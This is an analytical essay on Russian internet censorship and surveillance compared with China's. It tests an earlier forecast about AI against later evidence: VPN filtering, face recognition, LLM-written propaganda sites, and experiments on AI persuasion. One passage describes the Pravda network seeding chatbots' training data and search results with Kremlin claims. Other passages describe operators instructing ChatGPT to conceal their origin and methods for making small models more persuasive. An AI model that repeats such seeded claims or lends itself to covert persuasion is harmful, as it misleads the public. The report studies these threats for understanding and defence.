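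During mobile shutdowns, users may still be able to reach a "white list" of permitted sites. This is stricter in principle than the Great Firewall, which lets traffic through unless it matches something forbidden. But some white-list sites carry banned material, including advertisements for VPNs, and Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reported that the digital ministry began to act against them in August. Ten VPN services reported tighter blocking in the week after September's parliamentary elections, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). Officials may have waited to avoid annoying voters, which would mean that elections still restrained them somewhat, but the timing alone is thin evidence for this.

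### Where Russia still differs

The strongest argument that Russia still differs from China is about capacity. The Carnegie Endowment's *Digital Authoritarianism With Russian Characteristics?* (2021) argued that Moscow was not copying Beijing wholesale and found "vast gaps" between what officials wanted and what they could do. *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (Epifanova and Dietrich, 2022) likewise argued that the government was spending too little on digital development to achieve its aims. Both papers predate most of the blocking described above, and in that area, at least, Russia has gone much further than they might suggest.

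Other differences have lasted better. Russia still has many private providers, and *Circumventing the Sovereignization of the Russian Internet* stresses how far Roskomnadzor depends on them and on the owners of digital businesses. The inspection boxes reduce this dependence but don't end it. OONI's *Censorship Chronicles* found most networks blocking the same sites at the same time, which suggests Roskomnadzor manages the blocks centrally through boxes spread across the providers. Russia had also not cut itself off from the global internet after the 2022 bans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Russia's War Against Ukraine Catalyzing Internet Fragmentation*.

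Russia still uses the other methods Kerr describes alongside blocking. Coda Story's *Putin's Panopticon* argues that Russia follows the Chinese model but adapts it. It reports that the FSB demanded round-the-clock access to the smart home system of the technology company Yandex. Yandex refused and was fined 10,000 roubles, about $120. Coda Story infers from the small fine that the real pressure came through other channels, much as it had with VKontakte.

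Russia now blocks too much to be a model of limited blocking, but its methods are less precise than those Weber described in China. It switches off mobile internet in particular regions, which it would have less need to do if it could reliably remove individual posts within minutes. Ramesh and colleagues count such shutdowns among the "unsophisticated" ways to control a network with many separate owners.

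### Which approach other governments copy

Kerr expected the Russian approach to spread because it is less demanding than China's. A government needs money, engineers and organisation to filter a national network, but it can pass vague laws and prosecute a few people with the institutions it already has. Polyakova and Meserole (2019) also thought Russia's cheaper approach would transfer more easily to most countries, even though China had by then exported surveillance systems to at least 18 countries.

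Kerr's best evidence of copying comes from Russia's neighbours. In her 2018 article, she counts at least nine other former Soviet states that had copied aspects of Russia's approach to electronic surveillance, including SORM. The nine are all the non-Baltic states except Armenia and Georgia. Belarus, for example, introduced SORM by presidential order in 2010, and the Russian company Digiton supplied much of the equipment. In 2012, Kyrgyzstan's security agency drafted a regulation modelled on SORM, and a parliamentary committee found Russian devices much cheaper than those of Verint, an Israeli competitor.

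This count does not show that the whole Russian model is easy to copy, since SORM is only one part of it. By Kerr's account, only Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had sophisticated systems, and an attempt by Azerbaijan in the 2000s had failed. Many of the region's security agencies began as branches of the KGB, so they shared laws, habits and contacts with Moscow that governments elsewhere lack. Israeli offices of multinational companies also helped build the monitoring centres in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

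Weber thinks China's technology gives it an advantage over Russia in world markets. Chinese companies develop surveillance equipment for a huge market at home and then sell it abroad, as in a $1.2 billion deal with Venezuela that included 30,000 cameras. Chinese military intelligence also trained Sri Lankan officials to filter websites. Even in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, Weber writes, China has been updating old SORM equipment.

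Morgus agrees with Weber about trade. He found that Russian companies had limited success outside Belarus and Central Asia, and he considered Russia's ability to spread authoritarianism through trade "minute" compared with China's. The Russian supplier Protei claimed more than 300 customers in 26 countries, including several in the Middle East, but that claim does not show what each customer bought. Recorded Future was still tracking Russian surveillance equipment in Central Asia and Latin America in 2025. Morgus thought Russia was better at promoting its approach through diplomacy, especially at the United Nations, where Russia argues that each state has the right to control information within its borders.

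Kerr's claim about imitation and Weber and Morgus's claim about sales can both be right, because a government that copies a Russian law buys nothing and so would not appear in export figures. Sales figures may also overstate China's influence. James Lewis, a sceptic, points out in chapter 12 that a country can buy Chinese equipment without acquiring the institutions of social control that make it effective in China.

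But imitation is much harder to prove than a sale. Ramesh and colleagues describe Britain's legal framework for restricting content as almost identical to Russia's, and find that private providers also do the blocking in India and Indonesia. These similarities alone are no reason to think any of these countries copied Russia. Kerr's evidence from the former Soviet Union is stronger because she can often identify a particular Russian law, doctrine or supplier.

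The inspection boxes may be easier to copy than anything in Kerr's account. Xue and colleagues warn that they could become a blueprint for other countries with many private providers, and cite earlier research that Russia was already exporting censorship techniques. Roya Ensafi, an author of both network studies, told the University of Michigan that such a system could easily work in countries with similar networks, such as the United States and Portugal. This is a problem for Kerr's forecast, because she expected governments to choose the Russian approach partly because they could not manage systematic censorship. If boxes costing a few thousand dollars each make such censorship practical, governments have only political reasons to limit blocking, and those reasons did not last in Russia.

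## What AI adds: Kerr's forecast and the record since

Kerr's forecast about AI is conditional and takes up only the last few paragraphs of her chapter. She first asked whether AI might let states that had struggled to censor the internet do so thoroughly and achieve "more perfect law enforcement". But she thought Russia would more likely use AI to strengthen its limited censorship and propaganda if they kept working. Her examples were more precise microtargeting (using people's data to fit a message to an individual or small group), more emotional manipulation, and more believable propaganda. She expected Russia to use the same tools at home and abroad.

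It is more useful to look at what Russia has done with AI, and at whether AI persuades people in the ways Kerr expected, than to argue over whether the forecast's condition still holds. Russia moved to much wider blocking after 2019, so a defender could say that the condition failed and the forecast no longer applies. That defence would make the forecast almost impossible to test, because any Russian use of AI for filtering could count as proof that the condition had failed.

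Kerr adds that the SORM interception system and the data storage laws probably give the government plenty of data to experiment with. But Wright points out in the same collection that AI needs well-labelled data, such as tax, medical or police records that confirm who someone is and what they did. Intercepted traffic has no such labels, and much of it is encrypted.

One of her examples also claimed more than the evidence then supported. She wrote that chatbots were "finally passing" the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone, though she limited this to some experiments in certain settings. Much stronger evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time. Participants took OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time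 when it was told to adopt a persona. Convincing fake accounts are therefore easier to run than they were in 2019, although a machine that passes for human may not change anyone's mind.

### Why Wright expected more filtering

Wright reached a different conclusion in chapter 3. He thought AI had improved most at perception, such as recognising faces and images, which helps a government more with surveillance, filtering and prediction than with propaganda. A state could use people's data to identify likely dissenters before they acted. He therefore thought AI suited China best. Russia had no technology giants like Alibaba or Tencent, so he expected its AI surveillance to be much more limited unless it could get systems from abroad.

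In chapter 22 Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, describes how far behind Russia was in AI. In late 2017 its AI market was worth about 700 million roubles ($12.5 million), while American and Chinese companies were spending billions of dollars. By June 2019 Russians were discussing investment of around 90 billion roubles, still a small fraction of the world total.

Neither chapter rules out Kerr's forecast. Wright says AI would also help the authoritarian parts of a hybrid regime. Bendett found very little public information about AI in Russian domestic security, but he thought Russia would probably use it to "manage" the information its own citizens see, which is close to Kerr's view. Russia could evidently do well in one kind of AI without technology giants. Bendett mentions a Russian company, NtechLab, whose face recognition software won an international competition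 in 2015 and was later used by Russian police for surveillance.

### Scanning posts and filtering traffic

Roskomnadzor has used AI to search for banned posts. In 2023 a centre under its control announced Oculus, a neural network that scans images for extremism, calls to illegal gatherings, drugs, suicide and "LGBT propaganda", according to Meduza's *Russian authorities announce launch of Oculus* (2023). The development contract was worth 57.7 million roubles (about $783,000). The centre said Oculus could analyse more than 200,000 images a day, whereas employees had processed an average of 106 illegal images and 101 illegal videos by hand. The comparison is misleading because the employees' figures count only illegal items, while the Oculus figure counts everything it scans. It also doesn't show how accurate Oculus is.

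Officials wanted to go much further. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) draws on a leak of more than two million documents, images and emails from Roskomnadzor. The files describe plans for machine-learning tools to watch opposition figures, independent journalists and almost any Russian who speaks out on social networks. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Roskomnadzor plans to use AI to monitor manipulations and social polarisation online* (2023) describes one planned system, Vepr, for tracking topics that officials thought might destabilise society, including criticism of the environmental situation and references to certain independent media. Vepr was due to launch by the end of 2024. The leak is good evidence of what officials wanted, but not of whether Vepr works.

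A system like Vepr would fit Kerr's account of Russian control better than it fits her forecast about AI. Officials who can search nearly every public post can still choose to punish only a few of the people they find. AI would then make selective enforcement easier without requiring the government to delete everything or persuade anyone.

The traffic filter is harder to reconcile with her forecast. Roskomnadzor has spent 2.27 billion roubles (about $29 million) on machine learning to help its inspection boxes filter internet traffic, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). The system runs a Russian-made model on the agency's own computers, but Roskomnadzor has disclosed little else about it. The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента* (2026) reports that the agency planned to spend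 almost 10.2 billion roubles on the boxes in 2026.

The main purpose is probably to find VPNs. A list of banned names and addresses works poorly against a VPN that keeps changing its address and disguises its traffic. Dmitry Kuteinikov, an expert at the digital rights group RKS Global, told The Moscow Times that the model is meant to estimate from outward signs how likely a connection is to be bypassing a block. He expected it to make all VPNs harder to use, but also to block some company VPNs and cloud services by mistake. Even a model that is usually right could make a great many such mistakes, because it has to judge an enormous number of ordinary connections.

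Leonid Konik of Comnews Research thought the AI was so far doing something simpler. He said it recognised signatures, the patterns that identify a service, and that this was enough to block banned websites. To do more, he said, Roskomnadzor would also have to analyse how connections behave.

The government has had disappointing results against VPNs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Roskomnadzor aims to block 92 percent of VPN traffic by 2030 and has been spending several billion roubles a year without success. Programmers who had left Russia developed many of the new VPNs and usually updated them soon after each attempt to block them. Oren (2026), in *Russia Considers AI-Powered VPN Crackdown as Internet Censorship Deepens*, writes that officials considered using AI to block up to 95 percent of VPN services but reportedly left this out of the latest draft of the national AI plan.

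The government still plans to keep spending on filtering. Meduza reports that the federal budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for it, though an industry representative quoted in TechRadar's *Russia’s battle against VPNs is entering a new phase* gives the same sum for 2025–2027. Officials also plan to increase the boxes' capacity 2.5 times by 2030, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kremlin to use taxes to take control of RuNet*. These budgets show that Russia is putting AI into the systematic filtering that Kerr thought it less likely to choose, but there are no comparable figures for its spending on AI propaganda, so we can't tell from them which use it prefers.

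### Face recognition and protest

Wright's expectations about surveillance have held up well in Moscow. In 2017 the city announced a network of 160,000 cameras, with more than 3,000 connected to face recognition, according to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021. The system also relied on American technology, the kind of foreign help Wright thought Russia would need.

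Not all of these cases prove that an algorithm identified someone. Reuters reports that officials used city camera footage to identify protesters in most of the cases that relied on surveillance, but only a few cases directly mention face recognition. *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, a report by the Russian rights group OVD-Info, describes how the authorities hide the use of face recognition in such cases. Defendants can hardly challenge a method that doesn't appear in their files. Reuters counted 153 appeals against guilty verdicts, of which about 90 percent failed.

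Nikolay Glukhin's case is better documented. He held a solo demonstration without notifying the authorities, and police used face recognition when they investigated him, according to the European Court of Human Rights (2023). They later arrested him on a Moscow metro train. The court found that this use of face recognition violated his rights to privacy and free expression, as ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights* explains.

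After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, police also began to detain people before they could protest. OVD-Info counted 141 preventive detentions using face recognition that year, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. This is a crude version of the prediction Wright described. The cameras may only have found people already on a police list, so the detentions don't show that AI predicted who would protest.

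Police can use the same cameras for new purposes at little extra cost. The Insider's *Facial recognition used in Moscow metro to detain military draft evaders* cites a Russian civic group's report that police used them to catch a 19-year-old man who was disputing his draft order. His advisers had told him to stay out of the metro. Such arrests may deter many people whom the police never look for, much as a few prosecutions for online posts do.

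### Propaganda made with language models

The best evidence for Kerr's forecast about propaganda comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles from other outlets and changed little more than the name of the source. It then began rewriting them with an OpenAI language model. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that described an article as favouring Republicans and Donald Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light".

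After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier period. It also covered a wider range of topics, and its average score on a measure of how evenly articles were spread across topics rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The operators could now take a story from a mainstream outlet such as Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and give it the slant they wanted. They also had the model score articles for importance, probably to help choose which to use. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time.

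The articles did not become more persuasive. The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. So AI gave the operators more material of about the same quality, whereas Kerr had expected more believable propaganda.

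Most of this material was probably background. It made DC Weekly look like a working news site, so that the operators could add false stories they had written more carefully. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did members of the US Congress. An experiment on individual articles would miss some of AI's value to such an operation, because the ordinary news around the yacht story might help convince a reader that it is true.

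A more recent operation used AI in a similar supporting role. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. People in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts and comments promoting it, and told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian. The institute's website relied on older methods. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere, including one on migration credited to an Australian professor of food science. Most of the social media posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

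Other operations have also adopted AI, often with poor results, according to NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025). The analytics company Graphika studied nine state-sponsored campaigns, including some it linked to Russia and China, and found that all of them increasingly used AI for text, images, video or translation.

All these operations were aimed at least partly at foreigners, but Kerr expected Russia to use the same tools at home. There is much less evidence about domestic use. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, and a team writing for Russian readers could easily use a Russian model instead, so OpenAI would be unlikely to notice its work.

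Kerr did not foresee that propagandists might try to influence chatbots as well as use them. The Pravda network is a group of websites republishing pro-Kremlin material in many languages, and some researchers suspect it is meant to get into chatbots' training data and search results. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Alyukov and colleagues disputed this the same year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. In their tests of four chatbots, 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They thought chatbots cited such sites mainly when there was little coverage of a subject in better sources.

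The two results may differ largely because the questions were different. An audit built around claims from the network will find more errors than most users would see. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the network has the most influence on obscure subjects, and reliable news organisations could reduce that influence by publishing more about them.

### Does personalised AI persuade people?

Kerr's main example of microtargeting was Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. She wrote that it had shown how AI and big data allow ever more precise targeting. But precise targeting does not necessarily change many votes, and the company had a reason to exaggerate what it could do. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly common ones using widely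 available technology, and that some people inside the company doubted their reliability.

Experiments with language models provide a better test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

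The researchers tried three ways of personalising the arguments. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial rating and reasons. The other two used this information, along with details such as age, gender and party, to train the model or to choose its replies. The table compares the average benefit of personalisation with that of other changes they tested or estimated.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
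|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

This is strong evidence against the idea that personal data makes AI much more persuasive in conversation. It is weaker evidence against microtargeting as a whole, because everyone in the experiments had already agreed to talk. Propagandists can also use data to decide whom to contact or to send conflicting messages to different groups, which the experiments did not test.

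The results also count against Kerr's emphasis on emotion, though they leave her claim largely untested. Telling the model to provide information worked better than any of the other seven strategies, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Some of these did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. But none was quite the kind of emotional manipulation Kerr had in mind, such as stirring up anger between groups.

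Hackenburg and colleagues' findings on accuracy may interest propagandists more. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. But inaccurate claims did not seem to make the models persuasive. In one test, the researchers told a model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than before.

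AI can still be very persuasive without personal data. The researchers estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than a group of people that included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

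Russia's lack of technology giants does little to keep it from getting persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues chose a small, freely available model's replies in the way shown in the table, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a laptop. This supports Kerr's view over Wright's, since Russia can get persuasive AI far more cheaply than it can build a surveillance system like China's.

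Getting people to have the conversation is harder. A discussion with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, but the participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. DC Weekly and the Burke Institute mostly published articles and short posts, which people can scroll past. The Burke Institute's operators did reply to real users on Substack, but typically to ask them to follow the institute's channel. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what Russian propagandists could do with AI than of what they have done.

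### How China blurs the contrast

China uses AI for the filtering that Wright expected. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples for a language model meant to flag sensitive content, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. It was unclear who had built the database. Wright noted in 2019 that AI handled context poorly and needed human help. Language models are much better at context, so a censor could use them to catch satire or indirect criticism that a list of banned words would miss. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI found people linked to Chinese government entities using ChatGPT for profiling.

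But Chinese operators also use AI for propaganda. In June 2025 OpenAI said that four of the ten malicious operations it had recently disrupted probably came from China, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In February 2026 it banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such refusals may have little effect, because operators can switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that this operator used more than one.

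The status reports described what their author called "cyber special operations". OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes these as a mix of online manipulation and offline coercion aimed at dissidents in China and at critics and officials abroad. The operators also used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to social media companies, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). If a company then removes a dissident's account, China has silenced someone on a network it cannot filter, and the removal looks like the company's own decision.

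These methods closely resemble the ones Kerr considered typical of Russia. They include fake accounts, intimidation and deniable pressure on companies, with the same techniques used at home and abroad. Meanwhile, Russia is adding AI to a national filtering system. Kerr expected AI to develop differently in Russia and China because their governments controlled information differently, but both now use it to filter content, watch people and make propaganda. China still appears to be well ahead in filtering and surveillance. The gap is much smaller in propaganda, since both can use the same kinds of language model and both have struggled to find large audiences abroad.
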